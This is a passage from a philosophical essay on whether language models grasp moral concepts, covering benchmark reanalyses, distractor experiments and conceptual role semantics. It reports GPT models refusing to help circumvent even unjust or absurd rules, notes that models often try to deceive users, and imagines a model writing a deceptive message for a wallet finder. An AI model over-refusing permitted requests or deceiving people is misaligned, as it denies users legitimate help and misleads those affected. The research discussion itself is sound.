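They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should not depend on one line of argument. When they rewrote these criteria to be more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

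The reanalysis makes it hard to treat a score of 70 as a sign of moral ignorance, particularly since good expert analyses also fell well short of a perfect mark. It is weaker evidence that models reason well. Four small models, including Llama 3.2 3B, covered 81 to 86% of the experts' points, almost as much as the frontier models, although the small models' ordinary analyses scored only in the fifties. Listing these points seems to measure knowledge of the considerations people raise, and Zhu and Lazar agree that organising them into an argument is a different ability. A weakness of the rewritten criteria is that GPT-5.4 proposed them and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models whose scores rose. More general criteria are also usually easier to meet.

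### Changes that should make no difference

Someone who calls an act wrong because of what makes it wrong should not change her mind when she hears about an unrelated bad smell. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 and three small open models change their moral judgments in this way, by putting short, irrelevant stories before moral questions. The stories were either pleasant (about a picnic, for example) or unpleasant (about a foul smell).

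On questions with a clear answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral option by an average of 30 percentage points. On hard questions, where either option broke some moral rule, the stories shifted the models' choices by 10 to 21 points. When the models judged other people's everyday acts, unpleasant stories raised Gemma 3 4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 points.

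Human judgement may have the same weakness. Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute these experiments. If people are swayed in this way and still have moral concepts, being swayed cannot show that a model lacks them. The models tested also had to pick an option without a chance to reason first.

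In a further test, the models gave verdicts and brief reasons for longer stories from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The distractors still shifted verdicts, by up to 28 points on average. But the moral values the models cited, which a classifier sorted into five broad kinds, did not vary significantly. If a verdict can change while the cited values stay the same, those values do not fully explain the verdict. Snoswell and colleagues say nobody had investigated this possibility.

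Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They used GPT-5.4 to write 1,000 short cases about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, in settings that ranged from close relationships to the treatment of outsiders. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first on its own and then with a distraction, which was one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, some irrelevant detail, or an unrelated chat history. Software measured how close in meaning the two lists were. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the lists' similarity in meaning stayed above the researchers' threshold for all eight models.

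These findings are compatible with Shaw and colleagues' results, which concern verdicts and come mostly from small models. A model might detect the same features before and after a story about a foul smell but weigh them differently.

A stable list can still be wrong, because a model that listed honesty, harm and fairness for every story would also produce stable lists. The 2026 study relies on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that models list the right features in clean cases. Its measure of similarity is also coarse, since "she had agreed to it" and "she had not agreed to it" have similar wording but opposite moral importance. Still, not every model can pass the test. Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the distractions completely disrupted the answers of a very small model, with half a billion parameters. Lazar co-authored both studies led by Kilov and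 the reanalysis of MoReBench, so much of the evidence here, favourable and unfavourable, comes from one research group.

Researchers also have to decide which changes to a dilemma are morally irrelevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes small additions to moral dilemmas that do not change the physical consequences of each act. One kind spells out the benefit of breaking a rule, another vividly describes the victims' suffering, and a third concerns the relationships between the people involved. Most people would say it matters whether the person in danger is the agent's brother, though a strict consequentialist would disagree. A model that changes its verdict when a stranger is replaced by the agent's brother has therefore made no obvious mistake, and the change only shows which moral view its verdicts are closer to.

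A competent speaker must also change their judgment when a morally relevant detail changes. Lazar describes an experiment in which users asked for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and in control cases a refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions, and xAI's Grok helped at about the same rate in all of them. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. Lazar blames posttraining for the failures and thinks the models can tell the rules apart. This explanation is plausible, because a model can refuse to help someone break a rule without judging that breaking it would be wrong.

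### Cases that people have not settled

Even where people have no settled view, researchers can check whether a model's judgements are consistent. Lazar and two colleagues took 100 statements from an earlier study of models' preferences and wrote seven versions of each, ordered by how strong the case for each version was. For example, the versions might range from saving one animal to saving thousands. They then had models choose between each version and various unrelated statements. If a model prefers saving ten animals to saving one, it should choose saving ten over a new public library, for instance, at least as often as it chooses saving one over the library.

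When the models compared the versions in a ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. They were less coherent when they compared a version with something unrelated. The best models then scored between 70 and 80%, and GLM 4.5 Base, which has had no posttraining, scored 10%. Models were more coherent about subjects close to those in their alignment training. Lazar suspects that a model's trained character does not extend far beyond that material, but he has not yet tested this. He also acknowledges that people are rarely coherent.

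In *Dialogue*, an online debate with a critic, the AI safety researcher Davidad is much more optimistic. He thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, frontier models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it is to be good. He calls goodness a "natural abstraction", a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it captures something real. He compares it to integration in mathematics, which aliens would presumably have discovered too, with mostly the same methods.

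The critic replies that neither people nor models have grasped what goodness is in general. Human morality works within ordinary experience and fails outside it, and models contradict themselves depending on how a question is asked. If anyone had grasped it, the critic would expect progress on questions such as abortion, the selection of embryos and the concentration of power. Davidad offers answers to some of these, saying for example that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first weeks of pregnancy and a great deal once the fetus could survive outside the womb. The critic objects that most babies could not survive without their parents either, and that many people already see moral weight in the first weeks. An examiner would struggle to mark a model's answer to such a question right or wrong.

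Davidad accepts that models often try to deceive their users, but he draws a comparison with learning calculus. A student who has grasped calculus still makes mistakes, but makes different ones from a student who has not, and improves faster with practice. Davidad and his critic disagree most sharply about evidence. Davidad thinks existing benchmarks are poor measures of a model's grasp of goodness. He regained his confidence over a year of talking to models about goodness, and he believes that people with long experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. The critic argues that anyone who talks to a model for that long gradually adjusts their judgement to match it, so their growing confidence is poor evidence.

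The critic has the stronger case on this point, since nobody else can check an impression formed in private conversation. Agreement between models would not settle the matter either, because they learn from much the same human writing. But the application test does not require a general grasp of goodness. Putnam and Nozick disagreed about welfare spending, yet both had the concept of moral permissibility. If models are unreliable in cases where human judgement also fails, that shows little about whether they have the concept.

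### What a pass would establish

On short written cases, the best models come close to passing the strong version of the application test. They can name most of the considerations that experts name, and distractions have little effect on which features they pick out. This makes it hard to argue that they have only memorised a list of acts that people call wrong. But Lazar points out that whoever reduces a situation to a few hundred words has already decided much of what matters. The features that a model lists may also not be the ones that produced its verdict.

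Even a perfect score on these tests would not show whether the verdict has any consequence role, because most of them end once the answer is complete. Apart from the test of ladders, which compares a model's choices with one another, they hardly examine how one judgement affects the next. The machine with two trays would do well on most of them if it had a printer that listed the relevant features on each card, correctly and in order of importance.

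A model could therefore get full marks on the wallet case even if it then helped the finder deceive the owner. Snoswell and colleagues judge that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, so this is a real possibility.

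## Role in reasoning and action as the test

According to conceptual role semantics, a thought gets its content from its place in a thinker's reasoning and action. If a language model says that keeping a lost wallet is wrong, then writes a friendly message assuring the owner that nobody has found it, the theory implies that the message may bear on whether the model has the concept of wrongness.

### What a role is

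The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who did much to develop the theory, summarized it in four claims in a paper partly reproduced in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. Words get their meanings from the thoughts and concepts people use them to express. Thoughts get their contents from their component concepts. A concept gets its content from its functional role in a person's psychology. That role includes relations to things in the world. Harman takes a concept's functional role to be any special part it plays in perception and in reasoning, including "practical reasoning that leads to action".

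Harman assigns roles to concepts rather than to whole beliefs. His example is the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola. Nobody has a regular use for that belief, but anyone can understand it because we regularly use its concepts in other thoughts. Similarly, someone who has never considered whether it is wrong to sell a dead friend's voicemails can understand the question at once if she already uses the concept of wrongness in her thinking.

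Block (1998) points out in *Semantics, conceptual role* that a thought's role also includes what it would have caused in other circumstances. The adult on the train may never find a wallet, but her judgement that keeping one is wrong still has a role, because she would post a wallet back if she found one. Some effects are irrelevant, however, such as happy thoughts strengthening a person's immune system, which might happen without having anything to do with what the thoughts are about. Block therefore defines a conceptual role as a functional role minus its non-semantic causes and effects, but this definition doesn't settle which causes and effects are non-semantic.

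Harman distinguishes using symbols to calculate, as in adding up a column of figures, from using them to communicate, as in telling someone the total. He thinks that calculation is the basic use and that concepts get their content from their use in working things out. When a model gives its user a moral verdict, it is communicating, and this doesn't show whether the model uses the concept of wrongness in working out what to do next.

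### Why role might be enough

One argument for the theory is that two concepts can refer to the same thing and still differ. Sinclair compares "German Chancellor from 1933 to 1945" with "most evil individual of the 20th century". Both may refer to Hitler, but the first leads to thoughts about Germany and the second to moral condemnation and perhaps certain emotions. If reference cannot explain this difference, the concepts' roles in thought seem to be the obvious alternative explanation.

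The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke, whom Sinclair quotes, holds that there is "nothing more to the nature of a concept" than a correct account of what someone who has mastered it can think. Anyone who denies this must say that two people could have exactly the same abilities to form beliefs, doubts and intentions and yet use different concepts. Sinclair adds that mastery consists in having the right dispositions, such as a disposition to infer that what is evil is not good. If a concept is no more than what people who have mastered it can do, and what they can do is follow its role in reasoning and action, then having the concept is just mastering that role.

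Burge's arthritis patients are a difficult case for this argument because they are internally identical but have different concepts. A defender can reply that each patient's community fixes the role of "arthritis", and that the patient takes part in that role by deferring to his doctor.

The theory also fits the way people learn some families of words. Block notes that students of Newtonian mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by using them to solve problems, because the words have no definitions in other terms. Moral words seem to depend on one another in a similar way. It is hard to explain "wrong" without mentioning what is permissible or what people owe one another, and hard to explain those ideas without using "wrong".

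This would help to explain why Moore could not define "good". If knowledge were simply justified true belief, the role of "knowledge" would consist of rules for applying the word exactly where one applies "justified", "true" and "belief", and anyone who had mastered those rules would implicitly know a definition. Sinclair points out that many roles have a different form. If part of the role of "good" is a connection with wanting or choosing, no list of conditions for applying the word could capture that role. A rational person who hears that an act is unpleasant can answer "So what?", but she will find that harder to say if she accepts that the act is wrong.

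### When the two halves do not fit

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior tried to refute the idea that rules of inference can give a word its meaning. He invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules, which Daniel Whiting sets out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*:

- From *p*, infer *p tonk q*.
- From *p tonk q*, infer *q*.

The introduction rule for "tonk" lets us infer "Grass is green tonk grass is not green" from "Grass is green". The elimination rule then lets us infer "Grass is not green". With "tonk" in the language, we can infer any sentence from any other in the same way.

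Each rule for "tonk" is harmless by itself. The introduction rule works like the one for "or", which lets anyone who knows that grass is green conclude that grass is green or snow is black. The elimination rule is one of those for "and". Together, the two rules let a speaker draw a conclusion that her premise doesn't support.

Nuel Belnap, another logician, replied that "tonk" has no meaning because adding it to a language is not a conservative extension. An extension is conservative if the new word doesn't let anyone derive statements in the old vocabulary that they couldn't derive before. The rules for "and" meet this condition.

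Dummett found a similar fault in an ordinary word, "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. On his account, speakers apply it to anyone who is German and infer that anyone it applies to is cruel. The fault lies in combining the two, since there is nothing wrong with applying "German" to Germans or with inferring that a brute is cruel. A speaker who accepts that Angela Merkel is German and not cruel can use "Boche" to conclude that she is cruel.

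A language model could have a fault of this kind and still pass separate tests of the two halves. For example, a model might learn to call a request harmful if the answer could help someone cause an injury, and also learn to refuse harmful requests. Each rule might look sensible on its own, but together they would make the model refuse to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife.

Timothy Williamson uses "Boche" to object to the theory itself. He argues that most people understand the word but refuse to make these inferences. If understanding a word required a disposition to follow its rules, only bigots would understand "Boche". Williamson holds instead that we find such abuse offensive "because we understand it, not because we fail to do so".

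Whiting suggests that "Boche" has the same literal meaning as "German", and that its offensiveness comes from conventional associations. Williamson anticipates this reply and points out that decent speakers are still not disposed to apply "Boche" to Germans. Whiting answers that this objection works only against theories based on what speakers do or are disposed to do. On a theory based on what is correct, decent speakers can recognise an inference as correct in the language but refuse to make it for moral reasons.

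But if recognising correct inferences is enough for understanding, someone could understand "wrong" by knowing how other people reason with it. An atheist can understand "sinful" this way, and perhaps the psychopath and the model understand "wrong" the same way. Anyone who thinks that the psychopath and the model lack something must therefore require them to use the concept in their own reasoning and action.

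### Sinclair's eight theories

Sinclair sorts theories of conceptual role semantics by three choices, one of which is whether the roles are narrow or wide. Narrow roles connect a thought with other states of the same thinker, while wide roles also connect it with the outside world. For instance, part of the wide role of "water" might be that H2O normally causes people to apply the concept. Sinclair assumes that any theory with wide roles also has narrow ones.

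A theorist must also decide whether the narrow roles are normative. On a normative version, believing that grass is green rationally commits a person to believing that it is coloured. On a non-normative version, the belief causes her to draw that conclusion, or she finds it compelling. A theory that takes rational commitment for granted cannot help explain norms in terms of something else, while a purely causal theory may leave out the sense in which misusing a concept is a mistake. Sinclair leaves this dispute open.

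The remaining choice is whether the narrow roles lead only to beliefs or also to motivation. On a belief-only theory, the thought that torture is wicked leads to further beliefs, such as that torturers have done wrong. On the alternative, a thought counts as the thought that torture is wicked partly because it is connected with disapproving of torture. The three choices have two options each, so there are eight possible theories of any moral concept.

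| Includes wide roles | Narrow roles concern | Includes motivation | Sinclair's examples | Why Sinclair rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Rational commitment | No | None | Practicality, Moral Twin Earth |
| Yes | Rational commitment | Yes | None | Moral Twin Earth |
| Yes | Cause and effect | No | Cornell realism | Practicality, Moral Twin Earth |
| Yes | Cause and effect | Yes | Frank Jackson, Michael Smith | Moral Twin Earth |
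| No | Rational commitment | No | None | Practicality |
| No | Rational commitment | Yes | Ralph Wedgwood | Not rejected |
| No | Cause and effect | No | None | Practicality |
| No | Cause and effect | Yes | Allan Gibbard, Simon Blackburn, David Enoch | Not rejected |

Sinclair objects that the four belief-only theories cannot explain why moral concepts are practical. If it is part of the concept of wrongness that a person who applies it has some motivation to act accordingly, a theory that mentions only beliefs leaves out part of the concept. He objects to the four theories with wide roles because speakers on Earth and Moral Twin Earth seem to share a concept of rightness, although different properties regulate their use of it.

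The two theories that remain explain this disagreement easily. One speaker is for pushing the man off the bridge and the other is against it, and each may want to change the other's mind. Some philosophers reply that the speakers' concepts need only be similar enough for an argument to start. Sinclair thinks this misses the force of the example, because the speakers disagree about whether the push is right, rather than partly agreeing and partly disagreeing.

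Both of Sinclair's objections rest on disputed premises. He presents the objection about practicality as conditional, since not everyone accepts that moral judgement is necessarily connected to motivation. The other relies on an intuition that Dowell rejects as evidence and Merli explains away. A reader who agrees with these critics and denies the connection to motivation could keep all eight theories.

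### Wedgwood's rule

Ralph Wedgwood has proposed an exact role for one moral concept, which a thinker uses in judging that one course of action is better than another, all things considered. He abbreviates the judgement that *x* is a better thing for me to do at time *t* than *y* as B(*x*, *y*, me, *t*). According to Sinclair, Wedgwood gives the concept one basic rule:

B(*x*, *y*, me, *t*) → conditional intention to do *x* rather than *y*

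The arrow means "commits one to". One state commits a thinker to another if, whenever the first is rational for her, the second is too, at least if the question of whether to adopt the second arises. The intention is conditional because she intends to do *x* rather than *y* if she does either.

To have the concept, a thinker must generally follow this rule, and not by accident. Her disposition to follow it must also be non-derivative, meaning that it doesn't depend on an independent justification for following the rule. A person who acted on her judgements about what was better only because a friend had promised to pay her to do so would fail this condition.

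If the adult finds the wallet and judges that posting it back would be a better thing to do than keeping it, she is rationally required to intend to post it rather than keep it. She is irrational if she keeps it anyway. She could hand it to the guard without violating this requirement, because she would then have done neither.

The psychopath is harder to assess because he said that keeping the wallet was wrong, whereas the rule concerns what is better to do, all things considered. He might think that keeping it is wrong but still the better thing for him to do. His intention to keep the cash would then follow the rule. To show that he lacks the concept of wrongness, a defender of Wedgwood would need a further premise, such as that a wrong act is never the better thing to do. Some philosophers deny this because they think other considerations can outweigh moral ones.

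Wedgwood's rule is also about the thinker's own options. When a model tells a user that posting the wallet back is better than keeping it, it is judging the user's options, while its own are to write the false message or decline. It might judge that keeping the wallet would be wrong for the user, but that carrying out the request is better for an assistant. Writing the message would then not break the rule. An examiner looking for a conflict between judgement and action should therefore ask the model about its own act as well as the user's.

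### Whether the rule reaches the world

Wedgwood (2001), in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms*, argues that a term's role in practical reasoning also determines which property or relation it stands for, if it stands for any. Moral judgements would then have an essential connection with action, as non-cognitivists think, and also be beliefs about a real feature of the world, which are two claims that are hard to combine.

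Wedgwood builds on Peacocke's proposal that a concept refers to whatever makes the rules for using it yield true judgements and truth-preserving inferences. Suppose the two rules for a concept F are to judge that a thing is F when it is green, and to infer from a thing's being F that it is coloured. If F refers to the property of being green, those judgements will be true, and the inference will never lead from a truth to a falsehood.

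Wedgwood extends this to rules that end in intentions, because he thinks that intentions can be correct or mistaken, as beliefs can. His own rule is right if B refers to a relation that holds between *x* and *y* exactly when it is correct for the thinker to prefer doing *x* and a mistake to prefer doing *y*. He says this is the relation of being a better thing to do. On his view, if it is correct for the finder to prefer posting the wallet, then posting it is better than keeping it, whatever the finder thinks.

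On Wedgwood's account, people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth who follow the same rule refer to the same relation, so they really disagree. David Enoch, who defends a strong form of moral realism, adopts this approach but does not accept that facts about the content of thoughts are themselves normative.

Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, reply that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". In Peacocke's example, one of the rules makes the thinker responsive to green things, but Wedgwood's rule begins with a judgement that *x* is better and places no condition on how the thinker reaches it. Someone who tossed a coin to decide what was better, and always formed the matching intention, would conform to the rule. It is hard to see why her word "better" should refer to a real relation between acts when nothing in her use of it responds to one.

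Wedgwood's answer to this, as Sinclair explains it, is that there are independent arguments that moral concepts refer to real properties, so the rule only has to determine which properties they are. Sinclair thinks this answer leads to a dilemma. If the rule alone determines what the concept refers to, the Schroeters' objection stands. If something else helps to determine it, that might be a causal connection with the world, but Wedgwood does without these, and Moral Twin Earth is a reason to avoid them. Or it might be something unrelated to what it takes to possess the concept. Two concepts could then have the same rule and take the same abilities to master, even though only one refers to anything real, which Sinclair finds implausible.

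He also questions Wedgwood's comparison with logic. Philosophers sometimes say that "not" refers to a function that turns truths into falsehoods and falsehoods into truths. Sinclair follows Hartry Field in treating this as a roundabout description of what "not" does in our thinking. Talk of what "better" refers to could be treated the same way. We could still call "posting the wallet is better" true, but only in the undemanding sense that it is true if and only if posting the wallet is better. Sinclair concludes that conceptual role semantics, in its most plausible form, supports non-cognitivism.

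Wedgwood's account requires that intentions can be correct independently of what anyone wants or approves of, which a non-cognitivist will deny. If such a standard exists, Wedgwood can say that a thinker who commits herself to intentions is answerable to it even if she is bad at meeting it. Sinclair would still ask what in her use of the concept connects her to that standard. Testing a speaker does not require settling this dispute, because both sides require a general disposition to follow the rule.

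### Which roles are essential

A concept such as wrongness has many roles in reasoning. Of three people who judge that keeping a found wallet is wrong, one infers that God forbids it, another that the finder deserves punishment, and a third that her son should not hear about it. If every such inference were essential to the concept, no two people would share it, and anyone who changed their mind about one of these inferences would lose it.

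Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, add that nobody could understand anything if understanding a word meant grasping its connections with every sentence in the language. To understand "measurable cardinal", a technical term in set theory, a mathematician would then have to be able to infer that Puck is an animal from the fact that Puck is a cat.

Some defenders of the theory say that two people need only have concepts with similar enough roles to understand each other. Whiting objects that this is circular, because to measure the similarity we would have to count the inferences they share, and two inferences are the same only if they contain the same concepts.

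Other defenders look for a smaller set of essential roles. One traditional suggestion is the analytic inferences, which are valid in virtue of meaning, such as the one from "bachelor" to "male". W. V. Quine doubted that there is a principled way to tell these from inferences that rest on general knowledge. Peacocke appeals instead to primitively compelling inferences. A thinker finds such an inference compelling, but not because she has derived it from something else, and she does not treat its correctness as depending on anything further. Paul Horwich suggests that the essential rules are those that explain the rest of a word's use.

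Peacocke's criterion gives clear results for some of the roles of "wrong". The step from "it is wrong" to "it is not permissible" passes. The step to "God forbids it" fails, since believers usually rely on their theology to take it. The result for blame is less clear, because someone who thinks that nobody has free will may deny that wrongdoers ever deserve blame, yet she seems to know what "wrong" means.

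Peacocke's criterion does not settle whether the step from "it is wrong" to an intention not to do it is part of the concept, since people who disagree about moral motivation can each apply the criterion and reach their own conclusion. Those who think that moral judgement necessarily motivates will regard this step as no less basic than the one to "not permissible". Their opponents will say that it depends on a separate desire to do what is right, which most people have and some lack, so it is derived and not part of the concept.

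Wedgwood avoids a long list of rules by making one essential. That rule can also explain some of the others, as Horwich would want. For example, a thinker who judged both that posting the wallet was better than keeping it and that keeping it was better than posting it would be committed to two intentions she could not carry out together, so the rule gives her a reason not to accept both judgements. But the rule covers only the concept of a better thing to do. Nobody has shown that a single rule could do the same for wrongness, which is connected to guilt, apology and other people's claims.

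### How much failure a disposition can survive

People who understand a word often fail to draw the obvious conclusion. Whiting gives the example of someone who knows that a man is unmarried but does not call him a bachelor, perhaps because she wants to confuse her listener or thinks he may have married in the meantime. Defenders of a theory based on dispositions have to say that she would draw the conclusion in optimal circumstances. Whiting doubts that anyone could specify those circumstances without using the notion of meaning, which the theory was supposed to explain.

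Harman states his own version more carefully. If two claims immediately imply a third for some person, and she accepts both and considers the third, she is strongly disposed to accept it unless she gives up one of the others. Even this is only a tendency. A person may keep believing things she knows are inconsistent because she sees no good way to choose between them.

The more serious problem is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. Block describes Saul Kripke's puzzle about someone who says that 57 + 65 = 5. He may mean addition and have made a mistake. Or he may use "+" for a function that is like addition except that it gives 5 for those two numbers, in which case his answer is correct. His answers could be the same in either case.

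Suppose a man returns every wallet he finds except those that belong to foreigners. He may have the concept of wrongness and apply it badly, or he may have a narrower concept that covers only what people do to their compatriots. One could count him as mistaken if he is disposed to correct himself when criticized. Block reports that some philosophers doubt whether this helps, since two people might also share these dispositions and yet mean different things. Others hope to specify an ideal that leaves out error, as the laws of free fall leave out friction, but there is no agreed way to do this.

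Normative versions handle single mistakes more easily, because a person can be committed to a conclusion that she fails to draw. They still have to explain what commits the man to the rule about everybody rather than the rule about compatriots. They also need dispositions to some extent. Wedgwood's version requires the thinker to follow its rule generally, so enough failures would show that she lacks the concept.

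Any fixed threshold, such as returning six wallets out of ten, would be arbitrary. It seems more useful to ask why the failures occur. An adult who keeps a wallet when she is desperate for money, but returns the next one after finding a job, has a disposition to return wallets that her desperation overrode. If she keeps every wallet whether or not she needs the money, there is little reason to think she has that disposition.

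An examiner could apply the same reasoning to a model that writes the message to the owner. If the model writes it only when instructed to comply with every request, the instruction probably overrode a disposition to decline. If the model writes it no matter how the examiner changes the circumstances, there is no sign of such a disposition.

### What a language model would need

Neither of the theories that survive Sinclair's objections includes wide roles. On either theory, then, a model's lack of eyes and hands does not by itself prevent it from having moral concepts, though it might prevent it from having the concepts "red" or "water". Block also mentions how defenders of conceptual role semantics reply to John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man in a room answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding any Chinese. They reply that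 understanding would belong to the whole system, including its means of perceiving, reasoning and making decisions. On that view, a model could have the concept "wrong" even though no single component of it understands the word.

The causal theory that Sinclair associates with Gibbard, Blackburn and Enoch would require a model's moral judgements to tend to produce a motivating state, such as a plan, a preference or a form of disapproval. In a language model, the nearest equivalent would be a state that steers what it does next across many kinds of task. Agreement between a model's verdicts and its conduct would not be enough, because posttraining might have taught it to call deception wrong and separately taught it to refuse certain requests, without either affecting the other. The causal role depends on what the model would do if its judgement were different, so an examiner would need to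 change its judgement about a message and see whether its decision to write the message changes too.

Wedgwood's theory would further require that a model be irrational if it judged it better to decline but did not intend to. A thermostat that fails to switch on the heating is faulty but not irrational, and someone who thinks a language model is more like a thermostat than a person will say that the model cannot be committed to anything. Records of the model's behaviour would show whether it generally followed the rule, but would not settle whether it can be committed to anything.

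The model's disposition to act on its moral judgements would also have to be non-derivative. If the model acted on them only because its instructions said to, it would be following the instructions rather than the rule that defines the concept. A disposition acquired in training could still qualify, since children also learn from their parents to act on their judgements.

If moral judgement doesn't have to motivate, Sinclair's main reason for rejecting the belief-only theories no longer holds. To have the concept, a model would then only need to draw the right conclusions from its verdict, such as that the owner is entitled to the money and that the finder owes an apology for spending it. The friendly message would not be evidence that the model lacked the concept.

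## Whether a moral judgement must motivate

Motivational internalists hold that a moral judgement necessarily comes with some motivation. In the simplest version, anyone who judges that she ought to do something has at least a slight inclination to do it. Externalists deny any necessary connection between the two.

Both sides agree that moral judgements usually motivate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a woman who joins protests outside an abortion clinic. If a friend convinces her that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop going. When someone agrees that they ought to give to charity but has no inclination to give, we wonder whether they meant it.

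Internalists also allow that other motives can be stronger, so someone who finds a wallet and keeps it to pay her rent, but feels bad about it, is not a counterexample. The motivation can also take many forms. Lenman (1999) points out in *The Externalist and the Amoralist* that someone who thinks swearing is wrong might try to stop, urge others to stop, bring up her children not to swear, or vote for the No Swearing Party. Only an amoralist, someone whose moral judgement moved her in none of these ways, would refute internalism.

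*Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) traces much of the interest in the question to an argument that originates in David Hume's work. Hume's followers think a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If they are right, and moral judgements necessarily motivate, then moral judgements cannot be ordinary beliefs. Realists who think moral judgements are beliefs therefore have a reason to look for amoralists.

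### Stocker's and Brink's amoralists

In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker argued that people can see that something is good without wanting it. One of his examples is accidie, an old word for the listlessness that often accompanies depression. A listless person may still hold the same opinions about what is worth doing but have no desire to do any of it.

In 1989 David Brink, one of the Cornell realists, described an amoralist who regards certain demands as real moral demands, not merely as what her society calls moral, but does not care about them. Brink thinks that such people exist, though his argument requires only that we can conceive of one. If being motivated were part of making a moral judgement, the description of the amoralist should be contradictory, like that of a married bachelor, but it does not seem to be.

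But people can describe something impossible without noticing the contradiction, as a schoolchild might describe the largest prime number. Lenman therefore thinks that Brink begs the question, because the amoralist is conceivable only if externalism is true. To show that the amoralist is conceivable, Brink would need to explain what her judgement consists of, given that it has no effect on what she wants.

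### Hare's inverted commas

Hare, who devised the example of the missionary and the cannibals, offered internalists another way to describe such people. They use "wrong" in an inverted-commas sense, to mean only that other people call an act wrong. The psychopath on the train might be doing this.

If this description is available, nobody can argue for externalism just by pointing to real people who talk about right and wrong but do not care. Lenman claims only that it undercuts Brink's inference from such people to genuine amoralists. It does not show that every apparent amoralist uses moral words in inverted commas. Brink stipulated that his amoralist does not use them that way, and an internalist who insists that she must is assuming internalism.

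Hare's account is harder to apply to an amoralist with unusual opinions. Suppose a man whose neighbours all eat meat contentedly concludes that eating meat is wrong, but goes on eating it without qualms. He cannot mean that his neighbours call it wrong, since they don't. Lenman replies that the man might think he understands his neighbours' moral code better than they do, as an atheist might think he understands Scripture better than believers do.

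This works for small departures from the code. If nearly all of the man's judgements were strange and none affected what he wanted, Lenman would ask "what the devil are you on about?" A committed person with equally strange views would be easier to understand, because her views would show in what she wanted and did. But Lenman's point is mainly about interpretation. The man could still mean something by "wrong" even if nobody else could tell what it was.

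### Smith's colour words

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), compares the amoralist to a woman blind from birth who uses colour words reliably. A machine attached to her skin lets her feel differences in how surfaces reflect light, so she calls tomatoes red and grass green as accurately as anyone. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered colour words, while others would say that nobody fully understands "red" without being able to have the visual experience of red. Smith points out that her accuracy cannot settle this dispute, since both sides already accept it.

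In the same way, an externalist cannot show that the amoralist has mastered "wrong" by pointing out that she applies it correctly, because the question is whether mastery also requires motivation. The analogy removes one argument for externalism but does not show that the amoralist lacks the concept. To show that, Smith would need to establish that motivation matters to "wrong" as visual experience may matter to "red", which an externalist will deny. Even the blind woman may have the concept of red. If Burge's patient could have the concept of arthritis by deferring to his doctor, perhaps she can have the concept of red by deferring to people who see.

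Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, treats the dispute between internalists and externalists as one about concept possession, and uses a similar comparison. After damage to the right side of the brain, some people cannot see a flat image as a picture of anything. Denham imagines giving such a man an enormous rule book that lists the shapes of familiar objects as coordinates on a grid. He has to measure the lines on a canvas and look them up before he can say that the picture shows a tree, whereas other people simply see the tree.

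Denham uses the example to defend the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that moral understanding depends on compassionate attention to other people, which also moves us. The comparison plausibly explains what an amoralist might be missing. But Denham still calls the man's conclusions judgements about the picture, and the man presumably believes that it shows a tree. An externalist could say that the amoralist likewise reaches a real moral judgement in an unusual way.

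Smith also has an argument that does not depend on intuitions about amoralists. When the protester changes her mind about abortion, her motivation changes too. An internalist can explain this by the nature of moral judgement. Smith thinks an externalist must instead suppose that good people have a general desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He calls this desire a fetish, because someone with no other moral motive would help a friend because helping was right, not out of direct concern for the friend.

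Externalists reply that a person can want to do what is right and also care about her friend. According to the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, the desire to be moral can lead someone to want to help, and that want can then continue on its own. So both sides can explain why motivation follows judgement in good people. Smith's argument is also limited to people who are good and strong-willed, so even if it succeeds, it would not show that every moral judgement motivates.

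### Depression and listlessness

Suppose that a year later the adult from the train is severely depressed. She finds another wallet and thinks, as she did before, that keeping it would be wrong because the money belongs to someone else. She leaves it on a hall table for weeks. She has no inclination to return it and feels no guilt.

Simple internalists hold that moral judgements always motivate, so they must say she no longer judges it wrong to keep the wallet. That is hard to believe, because she has not changed her mind and would give the same reasons if asked. Lenman, who defends a version of this view, counts wanting to want something as a kind of desire, and suggests she must at least wish she cared. If she lacks even that wish, he says, she is an amoralist, and he has already dealt with amoralists. The second half of this reply depends on his earlier argument and adds nothing to it.

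Real depression may be a poor example of moral judgement without motivation. Björklund and colleagues report Michael Cholbi's argument that depressed people do not lose their moral motivation. Even if he is right about actual people, an imagined case of depression is enough to challenge simple internalists, because they claim that moral judgement without motivation is impossible.

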